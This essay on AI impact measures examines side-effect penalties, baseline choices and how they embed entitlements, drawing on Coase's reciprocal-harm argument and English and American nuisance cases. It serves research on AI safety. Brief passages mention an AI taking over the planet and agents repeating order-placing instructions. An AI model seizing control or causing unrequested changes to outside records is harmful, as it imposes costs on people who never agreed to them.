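# Reciprocal harm and the entitlements behind measures of AI side effects

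## What an impact measure is and why it needs a point of comparison

An AI system can hinder one person while helping another, which raises the question of when the hindrance counts as a side effect. A delivery robot takes the lift and a tenant has to wait, or a shopping agent buys the last of some stock and another customer goes without. Yet a robot that never held anyone up would be useless. Researchers in AI safety, which studies how to keep AI systems from doing damage, have tried to handle such cases with impact measures. An impact measure is a formula that scores how much a system has changed the world, so that a designer can subtract the score from the system's reward. A side effect is a change the system makes to the world that its task did not require. Both definitions refer to change, so applying them requires a state of the world to compare against.

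### The robot and the vase

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gave the field its standard example, in which a robot has to move a box across a room and a vase of water stands in its path. The robot learns by reinforcement learning, which means it tries out actions and comes to favour those that earn the most numerical reward. Its designer has rewarded only moving the box, so nothing else that happens in the room affects the reward. Going round the vase takes longer and earns nothing extra, so the robot will probably knock it over. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such side effect in advance.

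In *AI Safety*, a blog post about research at DeepMind, Krakovna (2018) counts as a side effect any disruption of a system's surroundings that was not necessary to achieve its objective. If a robot carrying boxes breaks a vase it could easily have gone round, the broken vase is a side effect. If a robot breaks eggs to make an omelette, the broken eggs are not, because the task requires breaking them. Since this test depends only on what the task needs, the eggs are not a side effect even if they belong to the neighbour, and the vase is still one even if its owner was about to throw it out.

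A person hired to move the boxes would know things the machine doesn't. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) imagine a mover whose contract pays by the box and does not mention vases. When a vase is in her way, she walks round it. Courts and custom fill the gap in her contract with an implied term, and if she ignores it she may have to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel guilty. The same background knowledge can also lead her to go straight through, for example if the boxes hold medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need and nobody there cares about vases. But if the vase is sacred, the patients might believe that breaking it will anger the gods and slow their recovery, which would be a reason to walk round it after all. Her knowledge about vases is mostly knowledge about people, particularly about what her community will punish.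 An impact measure is an attempt to get much of the same good behaviour from a machine that has none of this knowledge.

### The penalty formula

Most proposals have the same skeleton, which Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, use to organise their review of the field. Slightly simplified, it is:

R(s) = R_task(s) − λ · d(s, b)

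Here s is the state of the world that the system has reached, and R(s) is the total reward it learns to maximise. R_task(s) is the task reward, which the designer wrote for the job itself, such as points for a box at the far wall. The baseline, b, is the state against which the formula measures change. The deviation measure, d, gives a number for how far s is from b. The number λ (lambda), which is zero or more, sets the strength of the penalty.

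Suppose the robot earns 10 points by going through the vase and 9 by going round it, and a broken vase counts as one unit of deviation. The short way then yields 10 − λ and the detour yields 9, so the robot goes round if λ is above 1. Suppose also that making an omelette earns 10 points and uses two eggs, at one unit each. Cooking then yields 10 − 2λ and standing idle yields 0, so the robot cooks if λ is below 5. With λ between 1 and 5, the robot spares the vase and still makes the omelette. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) rely on this effect in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* to separate intended from unintended damage. The penalty should outweigh the small gain from a shortcut but not the large gain from finishing the job.

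Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range of λ between the two thresholds can be very small and hard to find safely, so a designer who lowers λ step by step may go straight from a system that does nothing to one that does harm. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed λ with one recalibrated as the system runs, and derives formal guarantees on how often violations occur. However λ is chosen, in the vase case it determines how much delay the person waiting for the box must accept for the sake of the vase's owner.

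Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote an early version of the formula, U = u − μR, in which u is the system's goal, R the impact penalty and μ the penalty's strength. They capped u but not R, so that no success at the task could outweigh a large enough impact. Deviation is hard to measure because everything a system does or leaves undone physically alters the whole future, if only by moving particles about. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted to count only the important changes. One suggestion was to describe the world by millions or billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. A system that took over the planet could hardly avoid disturbing some of them. The penalty would be the largest difference the AI makes to the probability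 of any combination of their values.

Later measures count options instead. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed, starts from a number between 0 and 1 for how easily the system can get from one state of the world to another. For every possible state x it then takes the loss in reachability and averages the losses:

d(s, b) = average over x of max(reach(b, x) − reach(s, x), 0)

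Breaking a vase raises the score because it puts every state with an intact vase out of reach. Breaking a hundred vases puts many more states out of reach and raises the score further. Because of the "max", new options earn no penalty. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) use other goals instead of states. They measure how much the system's ability to do well on each of a set of auxiliary reward functions has changed, counting increases as much as losses. These functions need not be related to the task. All of these measures still depend on how the designer describes the world. Amodei and colleagues point out that a spinning fan may count as a constant environment or a constantly changing one, depending on the representation.

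### Three baselines

A deviation measure has nothing to work on until the designer supplies b. Three baselines recur in the literature:

- The starting-state baseline compares the present with the world as it was when the system began.
- The inaction baseline compares it with the world as it would be now had the system done nothing from the start.
- The stepwise inaction baseline makes a fresh comparison at each step, with the world as it would be had the system skipped only its latest action.

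A robot starts work in an empty corridor, and an hour later a tenant leaves a pram there. If the baseline is the starting state, the pram counts as a deviation, and the robot can lower its penalty by wheeling it away. Under either inaction baseline, the pram would have been there anyway, so wheeling it away raises the penalty. If the robot parks a trolley of its own in the corridor, the penalty under the ordinary inaction baseline applies for as long as the trolley stands there. Under the stepwise baseline, the penalty applies only once, when the robot parks the trolley, which then counts as part of the scene. The physical facts are the same in each case, but the choice of baseline determines whether the corridor is treated as clear ground or as a place where people may leave things, and how long a newcomer's trolley counts as an intrusion.

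Turner and colleagues, who introduced the stepwise version, noted that each baseline rests on a different assumption about how the world comes to suit the designer's real aims. Using the starting state means assuming that things were already well arranged when the system arrived. Using inaction means assuming that processes already under way would arrange them well. Using the stepwise baseline means assuming that those processes, including other people, keep readjusting to whatever the system does.

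"Doing nothing" needs a definition too. Armstrong and Levinstein meant that nobody ever successfully switched the AI on. To make this exact, they imagined the start signal passing along a wire through an unstable gas, with a tiny chance of failing to arrive. Krakovna and colleagues meant that the system is running but takes a null action at every step. These definitions can lead to different baselines, because people may behave differently when a machine is present, even if it does nothing. A null action is also not always harmless. Amodei and colleagues mention a robot that lets go of a heavy box it is carrying, and Lindner and colleagues mention a car whose driving system stops steering on a motorway. In such cases, a designer who wants a safe baseline has to choose a course of action to treat as normal.

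### Externalities and entitlements

The vase matters to people because somebody would miss it. Economists call this kind of cost an externality, meaning a cost or benefit that falls on someone who took no part in the decision producing it. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010), written for the International Monetary Fund, gives the traditional example of a polluting factory. The factory's owner weighs the costs of production but ignores the costs to the household near the smokestack, so the factory produces more than it would if its owner bore the full cost. Externalities can also be positive, as when a firm's research adds to knowledge that other firms use without paying for it.

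Amodei and colleagues drew the connection to AI themselves, describing the avoidance of side effects as a proxy for what designers really care about, which is avoiding negative externalities for other people. They added that if everyone likes a side effect, the system might as well cause it. Ideally, a system would understand the other agents around it, including humans, and avoid harming their interests. They thought practical systems like this were a long way off, and a penalty on change seemed like something researchers could build sooner.

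Side effects are an imperfect proxy for externalities, because either can occur without the other. A robot that spills paint on the floor of the person who set it to work has produced a side effect, but the spill harms no outsider. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces the effects of an agent's order for supplies on the vendor's books, a rival's revenue, the manufacturer's cash and, where the item matters for safety, the risk that workers bear. None of these people had a say when someone authorised the agent to buy. The rival's lost sale is an externality on the definition above, but it is not a side effect, because almost any purchase takes a sale from some rival and so the task required it.

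Calling a cost a *negative* externality also means deciding who imposed it on whom. *Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic model of AI agents that act through their users' accounts on online platforms, includes a term for the costs this use may impose on the platform and third parties, such as fraud risk, privacy leaks and extra load on the system. In the model, this cost falls as investment on the agent's side grows. This is a sensible way to model the cost, but a platform that shuts the agent out also imposes a cost on the user who wanted the errand done. *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) argued that such conflicts are reciprocal, since sparing one party a harm inflicts one on the other.

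Lawyers deal with the symmetry through entitlements. An entitlement is a position that the law or a moral rule protects when two people's uses conflict. In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, Calabresi and Melamed (1972) argue that the fundamental thing law does is decide which side will prevail, such as whether one neighbour has a right to make noise or the other has a right to silence. They deny that a state can avoid the choice, because if it makes no decision, the stronger or shrewder party wins. When the victim of a car accident has to bear the loss, the state has granted the driver an entitlement to be free of liability, and it will step in if the victim's friends try to collect by force. They add that "we must start somewhere," even though people may later trade their way out of the position the law gives them.

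A baseline is also a starting point. A designer who picks the starting state as the baseline in effect favors an empty corridor, while one who picks inaction favors the owner of the pram. It is harder to say whether the resemblance goes deeper, since a baseline is only one part of the formula and a designer may have chosen it for engineering reasons.

### The hope for a simple notion of low impact

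The people who first proposed impact measures hoped to avoid questions of this sort. Armstrong and Levinstein began with the usual remedy for a dangerous goal, which is to add safety clauses to it. The designers of an AI that makes paperclips must forbid it to kill anyone. As it grows more powerful, they must also forbid it to imprison people, then to reduce their happiness or their sense of liberty, and so on. Armstrong and Levinstein meant low impact to replace this growing list. They suggested that a system that made a few more paperclips and otherwise took no disruptive action would be safe, even with a carelessly written goal.

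Arbital's *Low impact*, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, explains why this was attractive. Deciding which features of the world matter requires value judgments that are complicated and easy to get wrong. A list of bad effects covers only known dangers, so it may fail when the AI gains the power to affect something its designers never thought of. "Have fewer side effects" might instead have a "simple core" that a system could learn from a manageable amount of training, without first learning everything people care about. The worry was that this simplicity might not hold. Curing cancer also lowers hospitals' incomes and raises the world's population, and if only human values can distinguish those acceptable consequences from unacceptable ones, the idea is no longer simple.

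*Low impact agency* (2023), a review, found theoretical and practical problems even in defining low impact. Meanwhile, the need for it has spread beyond toy environments. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) discusses side-effect avoidance as background to its work on language-model agents, which are programs that act by calling software tools. It cites a finding that leading agents often repeat an instruction that changes an outside record. They did so in 56 to 74 per cent of episodes in which the first attempt was still pending or the request had arrived twice. If the instruction is an order for goods, repeating it leaves someone with a duplicate that has to be returned.

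Designers call a measure value-neutral, or value-agnostic, when they intend it to work without any input about what people want or are owed. The comparison with externalities casts doubt on that aim. It raises the question of whether every impact measure must assume some allocation of entitlements, even if its designer didn't mean to supply one, and if so, whether it is still neutral in any useful sense.

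## Coase's argument and the court cases behind it

In 1960 most economists who wrote about the harmful effects of business followed the British economist Arthur Pigou. They started from the example of a polluting factory, and they wanted the state to make the owner pay for the damage, tax the smoke or move the factory elsewhere. Coase objected that they were asking only how to restrain the factory. He thought that because the harm is reciprocal, the law has to decide which side to allow to harm the other. He proposed avoiding the more serious harm, and for most of the article he measured seriousness by the market value of what each side produces.

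Coase gave figures to show how the usual approach can go wrong. Suppose that a factory's smoke does $100 of damage a year and that a device to stop it costs $90 a year. A tax equal to the damage would lead the owner to install the device. But if nearby residents could avoid the smoke for $40 a year, by moving or taking precautions, production would be worth $50 a year more if the factory kept smoking and the residents adjusted. Coase argued that if the state taxes the owner for the damage, it should also tax the residents for the cost that their presence imposes on the factory. The calculation does not settle who ought to bear the $40, because Coase set questions of fairness aside.

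### The cattle and the crops

His main example has a cattle-raiser and a farmer on neighbouring land with no fence between them. The cattle stray and trample the crop, which sells at $1 a ton. The yearly loss grows with the herd:

| Steers in the herd | Total crop loss (tons) | Loss added by the last steer (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 |

Suppose the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for the damage. He owes the farmer $3 a year with two steers and $6 with three, so the third steer adds $3 to his costs. He will keep it only if it earns him more than $3 a year after his other expenses.

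Now suppose the cattle-raiser is not liable for the damage. The farmer loses $6 of crops with three steers next door and would lose $3 with two, so he would pay up to $3 a year to have the third removed. A cattle-raiser who keeps it gives up that payment, so the steer still costs him $3. Under either law, he keeps the steer if it earns $4 and gets rid of it if it earns $2. The law does change who is richer. With a herd of three, the cattle-raiser pays the farmer $6 if he is liable, and otherwise the farmer bears the loss.

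Coase admitted that starting the bargaining from a herd of three steers was arbitrary, so he also tried four. A fence would cost $9 a year, so the farmer would never pay more than that to be free of cattle. He would offer up to $3 for a reduction to three steers, $6 for two, $8 for one and $9 for none. Going from three steers to two is still worth $3 to him, but the cattle-raiser could now collect up to $9 for giving up cattle altogether, instead of the $6 he could have collected when starting from three. The starting point affects how much money changes hands but not the final size of the herd.

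Sometimes the cheapest remedy is for the farmer to stop farming, even when the cattle-raiser is liable. For example, a piece of land might yield $12 of crops and cost $10 to farm, leaving the farmer a gain of $2. If the cattle destroy $3 of the crop, the cattle-raiser would rather pay the farmer anything under $3 to leave the land uncultivated than pay damages, and the farmer would accept anything over $2.

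The example began as an objection to Coase. *What Happened on Blackstone Avenue?* (Medema, 2024) reconstructs the story from letters. Aaron Director, who edited the journal in which Coase published, told him that a business that wasn't liable for harm would do too much of whatever caused it. Director mentioned courts in the American Midwest that had excused cattle-raisers when their animals destroyed crops. He wrote that the result was surely too much cattle raising and too little crop raising. About twenty University of Chicago economists debated the question with Coase one evening at Director's house, and Coase put his reply into the opening pages of the 1960 article. The example of the third steer answers Director's objection as long as the farmer can make an offer. If he can't, the objection holds, because a cattle-raiser who owes nothing has no reason to count the $3.

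### How judges assigned causes

Coase then turned to real disputes, most of them English cases in nuisance, the law on interference with a neighbour's use of land. In *Sturges v Bridgman* (1879) a doctor sued a confectioner over the noise from his kitchen. Simpson (1996), a legal historian, filled in the facts from affidavits in the Public Record Office. Octavius Sturges took a house in Wimpole Street, London, in 1865. Frederick Bridgman, confectioner to the Queen, worked round the corner in Wigmore Street, where he and his father had traded for about sixty years. A pair of 16-inch marble mortars, in which a man pounded sugar, almonds and meat, stood against the wall between the two properties. The trouble began in 1873, when Sturges built a consulting room against that wall in his small back yard. He found that the noise kept him from thinking or using his stethoscope.

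Bridgman argued that he had gained a right to make the noise by making it for decades. The judges rejected this because the noise had not been a nuisance until the consulting room was built, and the years in which nobody could have sued to stop it did not count in his favour. They granted an injunction ordering him to stop using the machinery. Lawyers often cite the case for the rule that a person who comes to an existing nuisance may still sue over it, although according to the legal blog London Law Map (2014), the UK Supreme Court later cast doubt on that rule in *Coventry v Lawrence*.

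The consulting room is the change if the baseline is the world of 1872, when the mortars were at work and the yard behind the doctor's house was empty. The judges' baseline was roughly what an owner in that part of London might ordinarily expect to do with his land. Bridgman's side warned that on this reasoning a newcomer could build a house among the tanneries of Bermondsey and close them down. The judges replied that a smell or noise might be a nuisance in Belgrave Square but not in a district given over to a noisy or smelly trade. They added that a ruling for Bridgman would hold back the building of homes. According to the Law Gazette, Lord Leggatt later explained that the judges mentioned Belgrave Square to answer the point about tanneries, and were not giving rich neighbourhoods better protection than poor ones.

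The doctor's lawyers seem to have realized that much depended on what counted as normal use of the room. Medical colleagues swore that the noise would also have spoiled it for ordinary domestic use. According to Simpson, this testimony was meant to preempt the argument that only Sturges's peculiar use of the room had caused the problem.

The judges in *Bryant v Lefever* (1879) spoke about causes more directly. Two adjoining houses of about the same height had stood unchanged for thirty or forty years. In 1876 the people in one rebuilt it with a much higher wall beside their neighbour's chimneys, and stacked timber on the roof. Air no longer flowed freely over the chimneys, so the neighbour's house filled with smoke whenever he lit a fire. A jury awarded him £40, but the Court of Appeal reversed this. Lord Justice Bramwell said that "it is the plaintiff who causes the nuisance by lighting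 a coal fire" where the smoke could not escape. He said the plaintiff could put out his fire, move his chimney or build it higher.

Bramwell then said that if the builders did cause the nuisance, they had a right to, and he called this "in truth the same answer". Lord Justice Cotton relied on rights throughout. He said that people who make a neighbour's house this uncomfortable are ordinarily liable. But this neighbour had no legal right to send his smoke away by that route, so he was suffering from smoke he had made himself.

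Coase replied that the man with the wall and the man with the fires had both caused the nuisance, since removing either the wall or the fires would have stopped it. The judges could blame the fires alone "only if we assume that the wall is the given factor", and they had assumed this by deciding that the builder had a right to his wall. Coming first did not settle either case, since the fires were older than the wall and the mortars were older than the consulting room, yet the party who had built something new won both times.

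In *Bass v Gregory* (1890), the court reached the opposite result on rather similar physical facts. For over forty years, stale air from a pub's brewing cellar had escaped through a shaft into an old well in the yard next door. The owner of the yard blocked the well, stopping a flow of air that his neighbour relied on, as the builder of the wall had done in *Bryant*. The judge made him open it again. The air in *Bryant* had been the general air that everyone shares, but here it ran through a definite channel, which the pub had used for so long that the law presumed a right to it. Coase thought this distinction had no bearing on the economic problem, which was whether cheaper beer was worth the smell next door.

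The two cases are fair evidence that judges' views about rights can determine whom they hold responsible, even when the physical facts hardly differ. They are weaker evidence about causes in general, because Coase chose them to illustrate an argument he had already worked out. The judges also had to decide who was liable, so when they talked about causes they may only have been restating their verdict.

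### Three claims about reciprocal harm

The statement that harm is reciprocal combines three claims, which people often run together:

- Both activities are necessary for the damage.
- Forbidding either activity imposes a loss.
- Naming one party as the cause presupposes a right.

The claim that both activities are necessary for the harm is factual, and anyone can check it by imagining each one gone. The crops would survive if there were no cattle, and the cattle would have nothing to destroy if there were no crops. But any event has many necessary conditions. A house fire needs oxygen as well as a dropped match, and an investigator who blames the match is picking out the unusual condition without deciding anything about rights. So a person may be able to single out one of two necessary activities without assuming an entitlement. It also doesn't follow that stopping either activity would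 be costly. If stacked timber alone had blocked the chimneys, and the builder had had room for it in his yard, he could have ended the nuisance for almost nothing.

The claim that a ban imposes a loss rests on the idea of opportunity cost, the value of what a person has to give up. Coase extended this idea to rights at the end of his article. He argued that a landowner really has a right to do certain things with the land, and that the cost of using that right is whatever other people lose as a result, such as a view, quiet or clean air. Almost every prohibition makes somebody lose something, even when hardly anyone regrets the prohibition. A good lock deprives a burglar of silver he wanted, yet few people would say that the householder harmed him, since the silver wasn't his. To get from "somebody loses either way" to "somebody is harmed either way", one must either count every loss as a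 harm or say which losses people have a right to be spared. Simpson doubts that Coase needed to blur the distinction between loss and harm, which lawyers and ordinary speakers both observe.

The claim about naming a cause needs evidence of how people choose which of several necessary conditions to call the cause. Bramwell's judgment supports it well, because he treated the statement about the cause and the statement about the right as one answer. Cotton's does too, since by his account the builders would have been liable if their neighbour had had a right to that outlet for his smoke. *Sturges* gives less support, because the judges relied on the character of the district and the future of building land, which one could describe as entitlements or simply as expectations about how people use houses.

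This claim about rights is the one that matters for impact measures. A designer can agree that the corridor is blocked only if both the robot and the pram are there, and that sparing the pram delays a parcel, and still deny that her choice of baseline gives anyone a right to the corridor. To refute her, a critic would have to show that fixing b in the formula grants a right in the same way that taking the wall as given does.

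### Rights before bargains

Coase had already brought rights into the argument in 1959, in an article on American broadcasting. Radio stations on the same or neighbouring frequencies interfere with one another, and Coase argued that a market could deal with the interference. Medema quotes the passage in which he used the doctor and the confectioner to make this argument. Suppose it would cost the doctor $200 to see his patients elsewhere and the confectioner $100 to stop his machinery. If the doctor has a right to quiet, the confectioner will offer at most $100 to be allowed to continue, the doctor will refuse, and the machinery stops. If the confectioner has a right to make noise, the doctor will pay him between $100 and $200 to stop, and the machinery still stops.

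The economist George Stigler later named this result the Coase theorem. In Coase's 1960 version, if market transactions cost nothing, people end up using their resources in the way that maximises the value of production, whatever a court decides about liability. According to Medema, there is still no generally accepted statement of the theorem, and the many versions that allow for small bargaining costs do not hold up. Calabresi and Melamed accepted that costless bargaining leads to an efficient outcome, which they thought followed from the definitions, but they denied that it must always be the same outcome. A right to make noise or to have silence makes its holder richer, so if people want more quiet as their wealth grows, a town that grants the right to silence will end up quieter than one that grants the right to make noise.

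The theorem still requires entitlements. Coase called the definition of rights "an essential prelude to market transactions", because the doctor and the confectioner have nothing to sell until they know who needs whose permission. The law has to favour one of them, even though, with free bargaining, its choice may not affect how the machinery is used.

In practice, making a deal involves transaction costs, which are the costs of finding the other parties, bargaining with them and holding them to account. If it cost $150 to arrange a deal between the doctor and a confectioner with the right to make noise, they would not make one, because together they would gain only $100 from it. The pounding would continue, costing the doctor $200 and saving the confectioner $100. Transaction costs can be far higher when smoke affects a whole district, since thousands of people may have to agree.

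Medema argues that Coase added these qualifications only after friends had read his draft of the 1959 article. The economist Duncan Black told him that some ways of reaching an agreement would have higher legal costs than others, and that bargaining in groups becomes impossibly complicated. David Cavers, a law professor, warned that a person with the right to commit a nuisance might threaten to do so just to be paid off.

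People who share a building with a robot are in much the same position as people who live under the smoke. A tenant who dislikes how the robot treats prams can't easily find its designer and buy a different baseline, so whatever protection the formula gives or withholds is likely to last. Calabresi and Melamed noticed that in law, too, giving someone an entitlement that is very expensive to trade has almost the same effect as forbidding its sale.

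Coase also thought that economists tended to overlook rights that were already in force. Pigou had contrasted state action with "natural" tendencies, and one of his examples was the uncompensated damage that sparks from railway engines do to nearby woods. But in Britain, a body acting under powers from Parliament generally owed nothing for such fires unless it had been negligent. The situation Pigou considered natural was therefore partly the result of earlier government action. Simpson makes a similar point against Coase himself. Coase listed inaction among the possible responses to harm, but Simpson argues that a court that leaves a loss with whoever suffered it has still taken a side. An inaction baseline raises the same difficulty, because law and custom still determine who has to give way to whom when the AI system does nothing.

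### Property rules and liability rules

Krier and Schwab, in *Property Rules and Liability Rules*, rank Calabresi and Melamed's article as perhaps the best-known work to have grown out of Coase's. Calabresi and Melamed argued that the state has a further decision to make after it has chosen whom to favour, which is how to protect the winner. Under a property rule, others may take the entitlement only with the holder's consent, at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, they may take it without consent if they pay a price that a court or some other public body sets. (The state can also forbid the sale of an entitlement altogether.) For a smoking factory with a single neighbour, this gives four possibilities:

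| Who holds the entitlement | Protected by a property rule | Protected by a liability rule |
|---|---|---|
| The neighbour | The factory must stop unless the neighbour agrees to the smoke | The factory may go on smoking if it pays damages |
| The factory | The factory may go on smoking unless it agrees to stop | The neighbour may stop the smoke by compensating the factory |

*Sturges* ended with a property rule, since Bridgman could restart his mortars only by buying the doctor's consent. Another of Coase's cases, *Cooke v Forbes*, is an example of a liability rule. Fumes from a chemical manufacturer blackened matting that a neighbouring firm had bleached and hung out to dry. The judge thought the firm had a right to use its bleaching process free from the fumes. But the damage was occasional and the manufacturer had taken care, so he refused an injunction and left the firm to sue for damages.

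Transaction costs are a common reason for preferring a liability rule. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a town of 100,000 people who would each pay $100 for a park. The land belongs to 1,000 owners, each of whom values his plot at $8,000. The park is worth $10 million to the town and the land $8 million to its owners, so everybody could gain from a sale. Under a property rule, though, each owner can refuse to sell. If enough of them hold out for a share of the extra $2 million, the total price may rise above $10 million and the town gets no park. Under a liability rule, the town takes the plots at an official valuation, but an owner who is attached to his plot may receive less than it is worth to him.

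Legal writers had overlooked the rule under which the neighbour can stop the smoke by compensating the polluter. To show its uses, Calabresi and Melamed describe a factory that burns cheap coal near a wealthy district, employs many low-paid workers and sells mainly to the poor. An injunction or an order to pay damages might put the workers out of work. If the homeowners can insist on cleaner coal but must cover the factory's loss, the air improves and the workers keep their jobs. The rule would also protect any claim the factory had from being there first. Calabresi and Melamed doubted that courts could apply the rule well, because a judge would have to work out how much each homeowner had benefited and charge each one accordingly.

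### The feedlot and the new town

A month before their article appeared, the Supreme Court of Arizona made an order much like this one, in *Spur Industries, Inc. v. Del E. Webb Development Co* (1972). The case concerned a cattle feedlot that Spur's predecessors had set up in 1956 in farming country about fifteen miles west of Phoenix. Three years later the developer Del Webb bought some 20,000 acres of farmland nearby, at $750 an acre, to build a new town called Sun City. The two then expanded towards each other, with Spur enlarging the feedlots from 35 acres to 114 and Webb building southwards until buyers began to resist. By the time Webb sued, Spur was feeding between 20,000 and 30,000 cattle, which could produce over a million pounds of wet manure a day. Webb complained that flies and smell had made more than 1,300 lots unfit to sell for housing.

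The judges upheld an injunction against the feedlot for the sake of the people who had bought homes in Sun City. They found no wrongdoing by Spur, and if Webb had been the only party injured, they would have felt justified in refusing to help, since Webb had knowingly come to the nuisance. But they required Webb, the plaintiff, to pay Spur a reasonable amount towards the cost of moving or closing. Collins, in *Indemnification Of A Nuisance Defendant For Costs*, describes this as unusual because courts that found a nuisance had traditionally either awarded damages to the plaintiff or ordered the defendant to stop.

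The decision supports the claim that forbidding an activity imposes a loss, because the judges treated the closure as damage to Spur and ordered compensation for it. It fits less well with the claim that naming a cause presupposes a right. In *Bryant* the builders had a right to their wall, and Bramwell concluded that they had not caused the smoke. Webb had a right to the injunction, but the Arizona judges still treated Webb as the cause of Spur's loss. They also inferred Webb's duty to pay from the fact that it had brought people to the feedlot, which reverses the order of reasoning in *Bryant*.

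The judges considered what a feedlot owner could have expected when he chose the site, as well as the physical facts. If Spur had set up near the edge of a city and the city had grown out to meet it, they said, Spur would have had to bear the cost itself. The cattle, the flies and the houses could have been the same in that case. But in 1956 there was no sign that a whole town would soon appear next to the pens.

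## Arguments that harm does have a direction

Several of Coase's critics think that harm does have a direction. The Arizona judges, for example, could say that Webb had brought people to the feedlot without first deciding who should pay. If people can usually tell from the facts alone who harmed whom, a designer could build that direction into a formula without taking sides over anyone's rights. But the critics disagree about where the direction comes from, and that matters more for impact measures than whether it exists.

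### Hitting and being hit

Lawyers commonly test whether an event caused a harm by asking whether the harm would have happened without it. By that test, the cattle and the crops both caused the damage. In a 1973 article on strict liability, which is liability without proof of carelessness, the American legal scholar Richard Epstein instead began with ordinary descriptions such as "A hit B". Swapping the names describes a different event, even though both people have to be there either way. Epstein argued that when A's force injures B, A did the harm. He added a few related patterns, in which A frightens B, compels someone else to hit B, or leaves a dangerous condition, such as a trap, for B to fall into.

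Epstein (1979), in *Nuisance Law*, called Coase's view "causal nihilism". Weston (1994), in *The Metaphysics of Modern Tort Theory*, thinks Coase has too many causes and calls his view "pancausal". Under the but-for test, even the victim's birth is a cause of every later injury. Weston also finds it odd to say that crops help to cause crop damage. The damage happens to the crops, so Coase has to treat the crops and their damage as separate things before one can cause the other. An account that makes cattle and crops interchangeable also leaves out the fact that the cattle trample the crops.

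A follower of Coase can accept that hitting differs from being hit, but Epstein needs that difference to identify the wrongdoer before anyone has assigned rights. Suppose A's steer eats corn that B sowed. If B sowed it on his own land, the steer has harmed him. If he sowed it in A's pasture without asking, he has a much weaker complaint, though the steer ate the corn in the same way. When force damages a thing, we need to know whose it was before we can say who was harmed.

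According to *Epsteinian Torts*, a review of Epstein's casebook, Epstein has the law first recognise each person's autonomy, then assign external things to owners, and only then protect both from invasion. Causation helps to find the "rights invader", but the outcome depends on who defines the rights and how. Even a sympathetic article, *Richard Epstein and the Cold War in Torts* (2011), which builds on Epstein's 1973 work, describes its own idea of causation as "normatively rich", so values are already part of that idea. In *Toward a General Theory of Tort Law*, Epstein (2011) answered a critique by Stephen Perry and maintained that a rigorous notion of causation can do without but-for tests. He may well be right, but such a notion can still depend on boundaries set by something other than causation.

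Blocked light and air are a good test of the force pattern because nothing crosses a boundary. The builders whose high wall stopped a neighbour's chimneys from drawing used no force against him. On the force pattern, the neighbour filled his house with his own smoke, which is what Bramwell concluded. But the man who blocked the old well beside the pub used no force either, and the judge ordered him to open it. Epstein's defenders could say that the pub had a right to that flow of air, but then the direction of harm depends on who has the right. They could also say that the judge was wrong and that owners may build what they like. That would be consistent, but it would entitle builders to block their neighbours' light and air.

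Legal systems differ on whether a landowner may block a neighbour's light, though in either case the shadow falls from the new building onto the neighbour. In England, someone whose window has had light for twenty years can usually stop a neighbour from building so close that the room goes dark. In 1959 a Florida court refused to stop a Miami Beach hotel from building a tower that shaded the pool next door.

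Testing for harm by whether something crosses a boundary also includes too much. Lamplight, cooking smells and piano practice reach the neighbours every evening. If each of these counted as an invasion, nobody could live in a town. The test therefore needs a standard for how much people must put up with, and that standard is also an entitlement.

### Harms, costs and assault

Besides defending the everyday distinction between harms and costs, Simpson objected that once harm counts as reciprocal, the argument sets no limit on which alternatives to compare. Coase usually discussed two activities, such as making cakes and seeing patients. But Dr Sturges could also have given up medicine, sold his house to a deaf person or written his lectures elsewhere. Bridgman could have retired, or pounded his sugar at another time of day. Either man could have killed himself. A judge who wanted the cheapest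 solution would apparently have to consider all of these.

Economists can fairly answer that every practical choice has endless options and that people manage by comparing a few sensible ones. But they then need to explain what makes an option sensible. Nobody in 1879 seriously proposed that the doctor abandon his profession, partly because he would have lost a great deal, but surely also because people thought he was entitled to practise. If so, a short list of remedies already reflects a view about rights, which is closer to Coase's position than Simpson intended.

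Simpson's other example is harder to answer. Some people have suggested that women should stay at home at night to prevent sexual assaults on the streets, and women have objected. In law and economics terms, the women might be the "cheapest cost avoiders", the people who could prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Simpson asked whether that should settle the matter even if it were true.

One reply is that Coase never meant his argument to go so far. He opened his article by limiting it to actions of business firms that harm others. According to Weston, Coase applied the argument only to cases such as two businesses with incompatible needs, and later scholars made it a model for injury law in general. But the scope Coase intended doesn't limit what his reasoning implies. If harm is reciprocal because both parties have to be present, then assault is reciprocal too.

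A better reply is that part of the argument still holds. The attack needs both an attacker and a victim, and a ban on assault does prevent the attacker from doing something he wants to do. But it doesn't follow that his frustration deserves any weight against her safety. An economist might give it some weight and trust that the victim's injury will always outweigh it. Simpson's question suggests that this would be a mistake even if the injury always did outweigh it, and most people would agree. The example therefore defeats the view that all losses are of one kind and that the party who can avoid them more cheaply should do so. It leaves open whether the noise of a mortar is more like an assault or a lost sale.

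Bargaining makes the difference clearer. Cavers had already warned Coase about people who threaten to create a nuisance to get paid off, and according to Medema (2016), the economist Stanislaw Wellisz started the wider debate about such extortion in 1964. Someone with a legal right to hit strangers could charge people not to hit them. The confectioner made noise because he was making cakes, so the amount he would accept to stop gives some indication of what the noisy work was worth. If someone has no use for hitting people except as a threat, the amount he is paid to refrain shows only how much his victim fears being hit.

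### The court that does nothing

Simpson explained why a court that does nothing still takes a side. When a factory's smoke causes damage, a judge may make the owner pay for all of it, for only the damage done carelessly, or for none, and each choice favours someone. Coase also had not said what background law would apply. Simpson suggested that in a state of nature Sturges, a former artillery officer, might have stopped the noise by attacking the confectioner, Bridgman, with a bayonet, unless Bridgman struck him first. "Doing nothing" about the noise might or might not include allowing such violence.

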